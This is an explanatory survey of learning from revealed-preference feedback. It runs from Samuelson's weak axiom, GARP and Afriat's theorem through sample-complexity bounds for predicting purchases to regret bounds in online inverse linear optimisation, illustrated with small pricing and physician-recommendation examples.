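# Learning to optimise from revealed-preference feedback: what observed choices can tell a designer about hidden utilities

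## The problem: setting prices for people whose preferences are hidden

Learning to optimise from revealed-preference feedback is a problem in game theory and economics. Someone has to set prices, tolls or pay for people whose preferences he cannot see, and he learns about those preferences only by watching what people choose. In the standard case, a seller posts a price for each of his goods, and a customer buys the quantities that suit her at those prices. The seller then knows what she bought and how much money he made, but not how much she valued the goods. He wants the prices that bring him the most profit, and he can search for them only by changing the prices and watching again.

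Game theorists treat the shop as a Stackelberg game, named after the economist who published the model in 1934. A leader commits to a strategy, and the follower acts after seeing it (*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, 2025). The follower's best response is the choice that gives her the most utility given the leader's strategy. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) applies this model both to a retailer and to a city authority that sets road tolls without knowing how travel time on each road grows with traffic. The authority sees only where the drivers go and how long they take on average.

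A leader who knew the follower's utility function could work out her best response to each of his possible actions and pick the action that served him best. Traditional treatments assume he knows it. Here, the leader has only revealed-preference feedback, meaning that he sees what the follower chose but not her utility function or any report of it.

### Purchases compared with surveys, ratings and bids

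A seller can ask people what they would pay, as market researchers do, but the answers tend to be too high. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay for a product with what they would pay when the money was real. Stated amounts were 21% higher on average. Many researchers had expected indirect surveys, in which people choose among versions of a product that differ in price and other attributes, to be more accurate, but these overstated by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. A seller cannot correct for the error by reducing every answer by 21%, because the gap was wider for expensive products and for specialty goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt also note that people may shade their answers if they suspect the answers will influence future prices, a problem that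 becomes important later in this history.

Ratings have a different weakness because the meaning of a score changes over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces, partly because raters gave higher marks without being more satisfied. Ratings also aren't tied to prices, so a seller could not convert five stars into a price even if the scale were stable.

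A seller can learn more from auction bids than from purchases at a posted price. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to her, and the seller then learns her full value. If he instead sells a song for one pound, he learns only that it is worth at least a pound to someone who buys it and less to someone who doesn't. But most shops and toll roads do not run auctions, and purchases still have an advantage over survey answers because they cost the buyer real money. This gives her a reason to choose what she actually wants, at least when she considers only today's purchase.

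### Quasi-linear utility and the price rule

To get more out of a purchase than "at least a pound", the seller needs an assumption about how the buyer weighs goods against money. Write x for a bundle, meaning a list of quantities, one for each good, and p for the list of prices. The bill is then p·x, each price times its quantity, added up. Let v(x) be the value of the bundle to the buyer, measured in money. Her utility is quasi-linear if it equals

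v(x) − p·x,

the value of what she buys minus what she pays for it. Castillo and Freer (2021), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, write the same thing as u(x) + m, where m is the money she has left. The two forms agree because the money she walked in with is the same whatever she buys, and so it has no influence on the choice. The assumption amounts to saying that a pound is worth the same to her whether she has many or few. That is reasonable for coffee and doubtful for a house.

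Now suppose she has picked her best bundle, and that it is an interior choice: she buys some of every good and could have bought a little more or a little less of each. If one more sliver of good j were worth more to her than its price, she would gain by buying it. If the last sliver she bought were worth less than its price, she would gain by leaving it on the shelf. Neither can be true at her best bundle, so

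∂v/∂xⱼ = pⱼ for every good j.

The price of each good equals its marginal value, the value to her of a little more of it. The exceptions are goods she does not buy at all, whose marginal value may be below the price, and goods she has bought up to some limit, whose marginal value may be above it. Roth and colleagues prove a converse. If v is concave (defined below) and the seller wants her to buy a particular bundle, then prices equal to the marginal values at that bundle will lead her to buy it, and no other prices that lead her to buy it bring in more revenue.

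With this rule, the seller can use the prices he set to infer the slope of v at the bundle she bought, provided her choice is interior. He cannot infer the value of v there, or its slope at any other bundle.

One small example from Roth and colleagues will serve throughout. There is a single good, which the seller makes at a cost of 1 per unit, and the buyer values x units at v(x) = √x. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x). Setting that equal to the price p and solving for x gives her demand:

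x = 1/(4p²).

At a price of 1/2, the buyer buys one unit and the seller loses 1/2. At a price of 1, she buys a quarter of a unit and he breaks even. He has to charge more than 1 to make a profit, but she buys less with every increase, and he does not know how much less.

Castillo and Freer tested how well quasi-linear utility describes real people by having 65 students choose among contracts for typing in tables from the Peruvian census of 1876. Each student faced 20 menus of ten contracts, in which pay was not linear in the number of tables. About 77% of the students chose consistently with some utility function. Of those, 86% also fitted quasi-linear utility and 82% fitted convex preferences, the kind that a concave utility function produces, but only 56% fitted both together. Roth and colleagues assume both together. The nonlinear pay matters because, as Castillo and Freer point out, when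 every unit has the same price, no set of choices can refute concavity by itself. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the standard model is a simplification even in a laboratory.

### Concavity, subgradients and the cost of learning

A function is concave if its graph never rises above any of its tangent lines. For a buyer of one good, this means each further unit adds no more value than the one before. For example, √x is concave. If a buyer values x units at √x, the first unit is worth 1 and the next three together add only 1 more.

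Strong concavity is a stricter condition. The graph must fall below each tangent by at least σ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, for some fixed positive σ. The maximiser is then unique, and any bundle nearly as good as the best one must be close to it. For example, if the buyer with value √x can buy at most one unit, σ is 1/4, and any purchase that brings her within 0.005 of her highest possible utility is within 0.2 units of the ideal one. Over longer ranges √x flattens out and σ shrinks towards zero, so such results are stated for a bounded set of bundles. Without strong concavity, purchases can jump. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) studies a buyer with a fixed budget and linear utility, so that every unit of a good is worth as much as the last. If two goods are almost tied in value per pound,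 a tiny change in her tastes can move a large part of her budget from one to the other.

Subgradients apply to convex functions, the mirror image of concave ones. The graph of a convex function never falls below a tangent. In his Stanford lecture slides *Subgradients*, Boyd defines a subgradient of a function f at a point x as any slope g for which f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) at every point y. Where f is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary slope. At a kink there are many. For example, every slope between −1 and 1 is a subgradient of |x| at its lowest point. Subgradients can guide a search for the minimum of f, because every point where f is lower than at x lies on the downhill side.

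Subgradients matter here because each purchase gives the seller a subgradient of a function he cannot see. Let U(p) be the highest utility the buyer can reach at prices p, and let x be the bundle she buys. If the seller changes the prices to q, she can still buy x, so her utility at the new prices is at least U(p) − x·(q − p). This matches the definition above with g = −x. In the example, U(p) = 1/(4p) has slope −1/(4p²), the negative of her demand.

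Researchers measure the difficulty of learning partly by query complexity, the number of decisions the leader must try, seeing the response to each, before he reaches a given accuracy. Subgradient descent is a method that repeatedly steps against a subgradient. Its standard guarantee is that it reaches error ε in a number of steps that grows with the square of 1/ε, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

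Query complexity ignores how much the leader loses while he experiments, whereas regret measures the learner's total shortfall, over all rounds, against a stated benchmark. Economists had studied sellers who learn demand as they go since Rothschild's work of 1974, but according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, a 2003 paper by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton opened the study of learning from posted prices with regret as the measure. Their benchmark was a seller who fixes one price in advance, knowing how much the buyers will pay. If a learner falls short of that seller by 1/√t pounds in round t, he has lost about 19 pounds after 100 rounds, or 19 pence a round. After 10,000 rounds he has lost about 199 pounds, or 2 pence a round. His regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so his average result approaches the benchmark. Amin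 and colleagues define regret as the average shortfall per round, so in their paper a good learner's regret shrinks towards zero.

Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) compares the learner with the best fixed decision in hindsight, given the losses that each decision would have brought. A seller cannot calculate those losses by holding past purchases fixed, because the buyer would have responded to a different price. In the example, the seller charges 1/2, sells one unit and takes in 1/2. He would have taken in 1 at a price of 1 if the buyer had still bought one unit, but she would have bought only a quarter of a unit, so he would have taken in 1/4. Stackelberg regret accounts for this by comparing the leader with the best fixed leader action, together with the responses that followers would have given to it. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With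 Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) uses it for a leader who meets a randomly drawn type of follower each round and knows neither the probabilities of the types nor anyone's utility function.

### Testing, predicting and choosing well

Records of choices have served three purposes. Economists first used them to test whether a person's choices fit any utility function at all. Others wanted to predict what she would choose at new prices. A leader, such as a merchant who sets prices, wants to use them to choose his own action well. Amin and colleagues compare the three. Their predicting merchant sells at prices that somebody else sets, perhaps a parent company, and wants to stock the right goods. Since those prices could be anything, he needs to know what his customer would buy at any prices. A merchant who sets his own prices needs to know which ones earn him the most, and that may take less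 knowledge. In their model, a buyer may like some goods so much that she buys them at every permitted price. The merchant cannot find out exactly how much she likes them, but he doesn't need to know this to set his prices.

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, give a more striking case. Their seller wrongly believes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. He tries two nearby prices, fits a line to the sales, moves to the price that would be best if the line were true, and repeats. Under fairly general conditions, his prices converge to the truly best one. The line predicts demand poorly at distant prices, but near the current price its height and slope are roughly right, so he can use it to work out whether raising or lowering the price would increase revenue. His prices therefore settle only where a small change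 would not increase his true revenue.

Whether a leader can price well without a full predictor of the buyer's choices depends on the structure of the problem. Besbes and Zeevi show that if the seller's model has only one adjustable number, his prices can settle at the wrong level or swing back and forth forever, and he may conclude that the market keeps changing when only his own estimates do. Amin's merchant, whose buyer jumps between goods, has to learn the relevant values exactly before he can price well. But Roth and colleagues found a large class of problems in which the leader can optimise profit without learning the utility function.

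The first of two recurring difficulties is that choices may not determine the utility function. Suppose the seller in the example charges 1/2 and sells one unit. The buyer's value could be √x or ln(1 + x), because both functions have slope 1/2 at one unit. A price of 1/4 would distinguish them, since the first buyer would take four units and the second three, but other functions agree with √x at both prices. Observing purchases at more prices rules out more functions but still leaves others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that many utility functions may be consistent with the same finite set of purchases. Some differences cannot be detected at any price. For example, adding 10 to v everywhere does not change the buyer's behaviour.

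The other difficulty is that the leader's own actions affect what followers' choices reveal. In the mildest case, a seller who never changes his price keeps observing the same slope of v. The problem is harder when the follower knows that the seller is learning. If today's purchase affects tomorrow's price, she may buy less than she wants today to appear unwilling to pay much. The seller will then misjudge her preferences if he assumes that price equals marginal value.

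## 1938–1982: what a list of purchases proves about a utility function

Economists used to explain purchases by assuming that a consumer had a utility function and working out what she would buy. In a February 1938 paper, Paul Samuelson objected that nobody still believed in utility as a psychological quantity. Without this belief, he argued, the explanation was circular, since it said that a consumer buys coffee because it has more utility for her, and the evidence for that utility was her buying it. He proposed starting from conditions on the purchases themselves. In a study of Samuelson's theory, Stanley Wong quotes him as saying that three postulates were a sufficient basis for it and that it included everything in the older analysis. Economists now call one of the three the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP.

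### The weak axiom and a two-purchase test

Take a record of several shopping trips. On trip t the prices were pₜ and the consumer bought the bundle xₜ, so she spent pₜ·xₜ. If some other bundle xₛ would have cost no more that day, she could have had it and took xₜ instead. Economists then call xₜ revealed preferred to xₛ. WARP is the condition that two different bundles are never revealed preferred to each other:

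if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ and xₛ ≠ xₜ, then pₛ·xₜ > pₛ·xₛ.

Anyone with a list of prices and quantities can check this. Suppose a jar of coffee costs 1 and a jar of tea costs 2 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. The pair (1,2) means one coffee and two teas.

| | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1,2) | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2,1) | 4 | 5 |

Suppose a shopper buys (1,2) on Monday for 5 when she could have had (2,1) for 4. On Tuesday she buys (2,1) for 5 when (1,2) costs 4. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so no stable ranking in which more is better can account for both purchases. Either she has no such ranking or her tastes changed overnight, and an observer cannot tell which from the purchases alone.

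If she instead buys (2,1) on Monday and (1,2) on Tuesday, she spends 4 each day, and the other bundle would have cost 5. The violation disappears, but only because she could not afford the other bundle on either day, so her purchases no longer rank the two.

### Chains of purchases

WARP compares purchases only two at a time. In 1950 the economist Houthakker pointed out that Samuelson's conditions could not settle whether a utility function lay behind the choices, except in the unrealistic case of two goods. With three goods, every pair of purchases can be consistent while the whole set is not. Suppose a consumer has 2 pounds a day to spend on one jar of coffee, tea or cocoa. On Monday coffee costs 2, tea 1 and cocoa 3, and she buys coffee. On Tuesday coffee costs 3, tea 2 and cocoa 1, and she buys tea. On Wednesday coffee costs 1, tea 3 and cocoa 2, and she buys cocoa. She has revealed that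 she prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee. Yet no two of these purchases break WARP. For example, she chose coffee over tea on Monday, but when she bought tea on Tuesday she could not afford coffee.

Houthakker's strong axiom rules out revealed-preference cycles of any length. A consumer whose demand satisfies it behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. Samuelson had proposed his approach in 1938 to do without utility functions, but by 1950 it could be used to test whether a consumer's choices were consistent with maximising one.

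Both men reasoned about a consumer whose whole demand function was known, that is, what she would buy at every price and income. Sydney Afriat, in 1967, took up the finite lists that economists actually have. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, turned Afriat's work into a practical method, and the condition most economists now test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Take any chain of purchases in which x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on up to xₙ. GARP requires that x₁ did not cost less than xₙ on the day she bought xₙ:

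pₙ·x₁ ≥ pₙ·xₙ.

GARP is more lenient than WARP about ties. A consumer who doesn't care whether she drinks coffee or tea may buy a jar of coffee on Monday and a jar of tea on Tuesday when both cost the same. Her choices violate WARP because she could have afforded either jar on both days. They don't violate GARP, which permits a cycle if every bundle in it costs exactly what she spent on the one before, as *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) explains.

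### Afriat's theorem

A test for utility maximisation has to exclude one trivial answer. A consumer with constant utility is equally happy with everything, so any list of purchases fits her. Afriat's theorem therefore asks for a utility function that is locally non-satiated, meaning that near every bundle there is another that she would strictly prefer. A function fits the data if each bundle she bought has the highest utility among those that cost no more that day. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following four statements are equivalent, as *Revealed Rationality* sets out:

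- Some locally non-satiated utility function fits the data.
- The data satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the data.

In the third statement's inequalities, Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λₜ is the extra utility she could have got that day from one more pound. The right-hand side is a tangent to her utility function at xₜ. It rises by λₜ times a good's price for each extra unit of that good. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so the utility of every other bundle must lie on or below this one.

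In the violation above, (2,1) cost 1 less than what she bought on Monday, so the inequalities require Tuesday's utility to be at least λ₁ below Monday's. By the same reasoning, Monday's must be at least λ₂ below Tuesday's. These cannot both hold when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. After the swap, each unchosen bundle costs 1 more than the chosen one, so the inequalities hold if, for example, both utilities are 4 and both λs are 1.

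From these numbers Afriat built a utility function. Draw the tangent for each purchase and, at every bundle, take the lowest of them:

U(x) = minimum over t of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

At a bundle she bought, xₛ, the tangent for purchase s has height Uₛ, and the inequalities guarantee that no other tangent is lower there, so U(xₛ) = Uₛ. At any bundle that would have cost no more that day, the same tangent has height at most Uₛ, so U, the minimum of the tangents, is also at most Uₛ. Every purchase was therefore a best choice under U. For the swapped purchases, with c coffees and t teas, U is the smaller of c + 2t and 2c + t.

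Checking GARP takes little computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reports that the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so a thousand purchases need about a billion elementary steps. But passing the test is weak evidence that Afriat's function resembles the consumer's own. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) notes that functions constructed this way take as long to describe as the data they came from, so they tend to overfit.

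### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

The minimum of several planes is always concave, so if any locally non-satiated utility function fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too. Such a list therefore can't refute concavity without ruling out every locally non-satiated utility function.

Suppose someone dislikes variety and values c coffees and t teas at c² + t². Her utility is not concave, since she prefers four of either drink to two of each. When the prices differ, she spends everything on the cheaper drink, as would someone with the concave utility c + t. When the prices are equal, she buys only coffee or only tea. The other person could make the same purchase, but would be equally happy with any mix. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) attribute the problem to what they call partial observability. An observer sees one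 bundle that she was willing to choose, but not whether she would have been equally happy with another.

The result depends on the shape of the budget. With a fixed price per unit, the variety-hater never has to choose between an extreme bundle and a larger mixture. But if she is offered three jars each of coffee and tea, or five jars of just one, she takes the five, whether they are coffee or tea. Under any preference that a concave function can produce, 2½ jars of each would be at least as good as the worse of those two extremes. She chose both extremes over three of each, which is more of both goods, so no concave function can explain her choices. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) identifies a family of budget shapes, including the ordinary linear one, for which a convex preference fits any choices that satisfy GARP. For other shapes, GARP is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

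### What a finite record leaves open

Purchases under a budget don't determine the scale of utility. If a utility function U fits the purchases, so does any increasing transformation of it, such as its cube, because it leaves the ranking of bundles unchanged. This is usually harmless, since changing the scale never changes what the buyer purchases.

Finite data leave a more serious gap, because they also fit utility functions that rank bundles differently. The function built from the tangents fits the swapped purchases, but so does the product c × t. A buyer with this second utility function spends half her money on each drink, so with 4 to spend on Monday she buys two coffees and one tea, as observed. The two functions disagree about bundles she never bought. The tangent function ranks four coffees and no tea (utility 4) above one of each (utility 3), while the product ranks them in the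 opposite order, with utilities of 0 and 1.

Varian responded by working out what all the utility functions that fit the purchases have in common, without choosing a formula for any of them. His paper covers both recovering preferences and forecasting demand. Suppose that on Wednesday both drinks cost 1 and the same consumer spends 3. Monday's and Tuesday's bundles would each cost 3, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to both. If she bought more than two jars of coffee, and therefore less than one of tea, her new bundle would have cost less than 4 at Monday's prices. Monday's bundle would then be strictly revealed preferred to Wednesday's, which breaks GARP. The same argument limits the tea, so she will buy between one and two jars of each if her tastes haven't changed. A seller can use this range, but it is wide, and it comes from prices chosen to make the arithmetic work.

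### Recovering the ranking from more data

The ambiguity can remain even if the observer knows her entire demand function. Her demand at a bundle reveals how much tea she would give up there for a little more coffee. This rate is the slope of the indifference curve through that bundle, which joins all the bundles she likes equally. To recover her ranking, the observer has to trace whole curves from their slopes, and if the slopes change too abruptly, he can trace more than one curve through the same point. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) discusses Lloyd Shapley's example of two different preferences that produce the same demand.

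Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, found conditions under which two different preferences never produce the same demand function. Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021) restate them in *Exact inference from finite market data*. Both preferences must be continuous, strictly convex, such that more is better, and Lipschitzian. Roughly, Lipschitzian means that two neighbouring indifference curves cannot be very close together in one place and far apart in another. If x and y lie on one curve and z is a bundle close to x, the distance from x up to the curve through z is at most a fixed multiple H of the distance from y up to that same curve. The same H must work throughout any given bounded region that keeps away from zero quantities.

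Malhotra and colleagues then consider what an observer can learn before the data are complete. If a consumer meets the conditions and strictly prefers x to y, and the observed prices eventually come close to every possible price, then some finite number of purchases will reveal that preference. The number depends on the pair, and any fixed number of purchases will leave some pairs unranked. The observer also has to assume that the consumer is Lipschitzian, because finite data cannot confirm it.

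The 2019 paper by Chambers and colleagues covers experiments in which a subject chooses between two alternatives at a time. The experimenter offers more and more pairs, eventually pairing every two alternatives in a set that comes close to every possible alternative. After each choice, she adopts as her estimate any preference that fits the choices so far. Whichever one she adopts each time, her estimates converge to the subject's true preference under two main conditions. First, preferences must be locally strict: whenever x is at least as good as y, some alternative near x is strictly better than some alternative near y. Second, the class of preferences she considers must be closed, so that a sequence of estimates from the class cannot converge to something outside it.

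An example from the paper shows why closedness matters. A subject can have between 0 and 1 unit of a good and prefers more to less, and the experimenter tests only amounts above 0. She could fit his choices with a utility that is 1 at zero, falls to 0 at some amount smaller than any she has tested, and rises back to 1 at a full unit. As she tests smaller amounts, she can move the dip closer to zero, so every estimate fits his choices but wrongly ranks having none of the good equal to having a full unit. She would avoid this mistake by considering only preferences under which more is better. Chambers and colleagues also allow for errors in the subject's choices. If the pairs are drawn at random and the subject is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices converges to the true one.

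In *Recovering utility* (2023), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert show that utilities fitted to more and more choices can converge to the wrong function, even when the ranking converges and the theory allows only one utility for each ranking.

### What quasi-linear utility adds

A seller who can assume quasi-linear utility learns more from the same purchases, because money fixes the scale of utility. If a buyer's value for x units were 2√x instead of √x, she would buy four times as many units at every price, so the seller could distinguish the two from a single purchase. The assumption sets every λ in Afriat's inequalities to 1, because each extra pound adds one unit of utility.

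This makes the test stricter than GARP. A buyer who buys one unit at a price of 1 and later buys two units at a price of 2 each fails it, because the first purchase implies that a second unit is worth at most 1 to her and the later one implies that it is worth at least 2. Her choices could still satisfy GARP, applied to a bundle of this good and her other spending, if she had become richer in between.

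The seller can recover the value function v up to a constant. Since price equals marginal value, observing how much the buyer purchases at every price from 1/2 down to 1/4 gives the seller the slope of v at every quantity from one unit to four. Integrating the slope gives v(4) − v(1) = 1, but v(1) remains unknown.

With only the two end prices, he can work out a range for what the extra three units are worth to her. At a price of 1/4 she preferred four units to one, so the extra three are worth at least 3/4. At 1/2 she preferred one unit to four, so they are worth at most 3/2. If he also tries a price of 1/3, she buys 2¼ units, and the range narrows to between about 0.85 and 1.21.

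## 2006–2026: predicting the next choice from earlier ones

Afriat had asked whether any utility function could explain a list of purchases. In 2006 Beigman and Vohra asked how many purchases an observer must see to predict the next one.

They used a model from statistical learning theory. Each day a price list and a budget are drawn from a fixed probability distribution that the observer does not know, and the consumer buys the best bundle she can afford. After some number of days the observer commits to a prediction rule. He succeeds if, with high probability, the rule is wrong on at most a small share ε of future days drawn from the same distribution.

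Zadimoghaddam and Roth report that if an observer assumes only that a consumer prefers more to less, no finite sample of her purchases gives him a useful guarantee for every distribution, however much computing he does. According to *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014), also assuming that her utility is concave does not help.

### Why a perfect fit may predict nothing

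Suppose a shopper spends 3 pounds a day. Cocoa and sugar always cost 1 pound each. When coffee costs 1/q pounds a jar, tea costs q pounds a jar. She always spends 1 pound on coffee and 1 pound on tea, so she gets q jars of coffee and 1/q jars of tea. She spends the last pound on either cocoa or sugar.

When q is 2, for example, she buys two coffees and half a tea for 2 pounds. On a day when both drinks cost 1, the same quantities would cost 2.50. In general, the coffee and tea she buys on a day with value q would cost q/r + r/q on a day with a different value r, which is always more than 2. She can therefore never afford one day's bundle on another day, so no purchase is revealed preferred to any other and her purchases cannot violate GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing, concave utility function fits her purchases whatever the pattern of cocoa and sugar. After a thousand days the observer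 can explain every purchase, but if the next day's prices are new, he has no reason to expect cocoa rather than sugar.

Beigman and Vohra measured this freedom with the fat-shattering dimension. Roughly, it is the largest number of price lists at which every pattern of clearly high and clearly low purchases is possible. It is infinite for the class of all utilities under which more is better. They also found a condition that limits how far demand can jump, which makes the dimension finite and prediction possible. The shopper above can switch between a whole jar of cocoa and none when prices barely change. If demand cannot jump like this, a purchase at one price list helps predict purchases at similar prices.

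### How many purchases are enough

Zadimoghaddam and Roth obtained explicit numbers by assuming much more about the buyer. In their simplest case, utility is linear, at most one unit of each good is for sale, and the buyer has a budget. She first buys the good that gives her the most value per pound spent, then the next best, until the money runs out. If she buys more tea than coffee, tea must give her at least as much value per pound spent.

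The observer can turn this into bounds on the relative values of the two goods. Suppose she buys tea first when tea costs 2 and coffee costs 3. A unit of tea is then worth at least two thirds as much to her as a unit of coffee. If she buys coffee first when both cost 1, tea is worth at most as much as coffee. After that, the observer can rank the two goods correctly unless the ratio of tea's price to coffee's is between two thirds and one. If such prices were common, he would probably have seen some already and narrowed the range. With d goods there are about d²/2 pairs to track, and Zadimoghaddam and Roth show that about d²/ε purchases suffice, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

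They extended the method to separable utilities, in which each good has its own concave value curve and the buyer adds up the values. The observer divides each curve into k steps and compares slopes as if each step were a separate good. He needs about (dk)²/ε purchases, and more accurate predictions require a larger k.

Balcan and colleagues showed that for linear utilities about d/ε purchases are enough, where d is the number of goods and ε is the error rate. For ten goods and an error rate of 1%, this means about 1,000 purchases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They treated the buyer as a scoring rule with d weights. She scores each affordable bundle by the total value of its contents and buys the one with the highest score. They could then apply a general result on how many examples it takes to learn such a rule. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no method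 can do substantially better for every distribution. If a linear utility explains all but a share η of her purchases, the observer can still get his error rate down to about η + ε.

The number depends heavily on the kind of utility. A buyer with Leontief utility uses goods in fixed proportions, such as two spoons of sugar to each cup of tea. Her purchases show those proportions directly, so the number needed does not grow with d. Balcan and colleagues also considered a learner who chooses the prices and budgets. If each value in a linear utility takes n bits to write down, he can find the function exactly, up to scale, with about nd well-chosen questions.

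### Recommending an action each round

A guarantee about future days from the same distribution is of little use if conditions keep changing. In 2017 Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider studied a version of the problem that assumes no distribution, now called online inverse linear optimisation. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a medical resident who learns by watching a senior physician. Each patient has a different set of possible treatments. The resident recommends one and then sees which one the physician chooses, but the physician never explains why.

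Each treatment is a list of d attributes, such as effectiveness and freedom from side effects. The physician has a fixed list of weights w, and from each patient's set she picks the treatment x with the highest w·x. If the resident recommends yₜ for patient t and she chooses xₜ, his regret after T patients is

R = sum over t of w·(xₜ − yₜ).

This is the utility, by the physician's own weights, that the physician would lose by following the learner's recommendations. The learner never observes any term of the sum. He also can't expect to find w exactly, because the data contain no information about parts of w that never affect a choice, as Oki and Sakaue (2026) point out in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*.

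The bounds below assume that w and every treatment are vectors of length at most 1. The last column sets all hidden constants to 1, so it shows only how the formulas compare.

| Year | Order of total regret | With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | √T | 1,000 |
| 2021 | d⁴ log T | 138,000 |
| 2021 | d log T | 138 |
| 2021 | exponential in d log d | 10 billion |
| 2026 | d | 10 |
| 2026 | √d | 3.2 |

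### One update in two dimensions

A simple way to reach √T is gradient descent, which Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, describe. The resident keeps an estimate ŵ of the weights and recommends the treatment that is best according to ŵ. After seeing the physician's choice, he moves his estimate a small step η in the direction of the difference:

new ŵ = ŵ + η(xₜ − yₜ).

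Suppose her true weights are (0.6, 0.8), his estimate is (1, 0) and η is 0.3. The patient can have treatment (1, 0), which is effective but unpleasant, or (0, 1), which is mild but weak. He recommends (1, 0) and she chooses (0, 1). The treatments are worth 0.6 and 0.8 to her, so his regret is 0.2. Her choice minus his recommendation is (−1, 1), so his new estimate is (1, 0) + 0.3(−1, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

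If the same two treatments come up again, he repeats the mistake and changes his weights to (0.4, 0.6). The third time, he chooses correctly. His weights are still wrong, and he would choose the worse treatment if offered (1, 0) and (0, 0.7), but it would be worse by only 0.04.

The steps help because both people choose their favourites. By her weights xₜ is at least as good as yₜ, and by his weights yₜ is at least as good as xₜ, so the difference xₜ − yₜ points at least partly from ŵ towards w. Each update reduces the squared distance to w by at least 2η times that round's regret, minus at most 4η² for overshooting. In the first update above, the squared distance falls from 0.80 to 0.26. If he starts from ŵ = 0, it is at most 1, and it cannot be negative, so his total regret is at most 1/(2η) + 2ηT. With a step of η = 1/(2√T), this bound is 2√T.

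### From √T to log T

The resident can also use her choices to rule out weights. When she chose (0, 1) over (1, 0), she showed that her second weight is at least as large as her first. He can keep track of the region of all weights that fit her choices so far and use its centre as his estimate. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used the centre of the smallest ball around the region and reached a regret bound of d⁴ log T. Gollapudi and colleagues used the centre of gravity and reached d log T in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021).

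The logarithm comes from counting cuts. Each mistake cuts the region along a plane through or near its centre and removes one side, which is a fixed fraction of the volume. Errors in the weights smaller than 1/T can be ignored because they add only a constant to the total loss over T rounds. A region about 1/T wide in all d directions has a volume of about (1/T)^d, so shrinking the region to that size takes about d log T cuts.

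Gollapudi and colleagues also used an ellipsoid fitted to the region to find a bound that does not depend on T. Such a bound limits the total regret however many choices are made, whereas log T keeps growing, though slowly. But their bound was exponential in the dimension, so for ten attributes it was too large to be useful in practice.

Keeping the region can take more computation as the rounds go on, because each round can add another constraint. Sakaue and colleagues (2025) achieved a d log T bound without keeping it. Their algorithm takes longer steps in directions it has learned little about and shorter steps in familiar ones. It records how much it has learned in each direction in a d × d matrix, so the computation per round doesn't grow with T.

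### Removing T, and the tight bound

Until 2026, no one knew whether a bound could be both independent of T and polynomial in d. Dewasurendra proved a bound of order d that year, but the method's computation per round grows like T to a power proportional to d. In September, Cai and colleagues obtained the same order with a short update rule that takes about d² operations per round, plus the computation needed to find the best treatment for the current estimate. Cogentic, an AI system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found their main result from a single prompt. The human authors checked the proofs and added applications.

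Cai and colleagues' learner also keeps a matrix, but scales each change to it by how unfamiliar the new direction is. The earlier proofs bounded the total loss from overshooting by a quantity that grows with log T. Cai and colleagues instead track a quantity that starts at d, falls in every round by an amount proportional to that round's loss from overshooting, and cannot become negative. The total loss is therefore bounded however many rounds there are.

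No learner can guarantee a total loss below √d. Suppose a coin toss sets each of the physician's weights to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the two treatments in round i differ only in the sign of attribute i. The earlier rounds don't help the resident guess which treatment she prefers, so he is wrong half the time on average. He loses 2/√d with each mistake, which adds up to an average loss of √d over d rounds.

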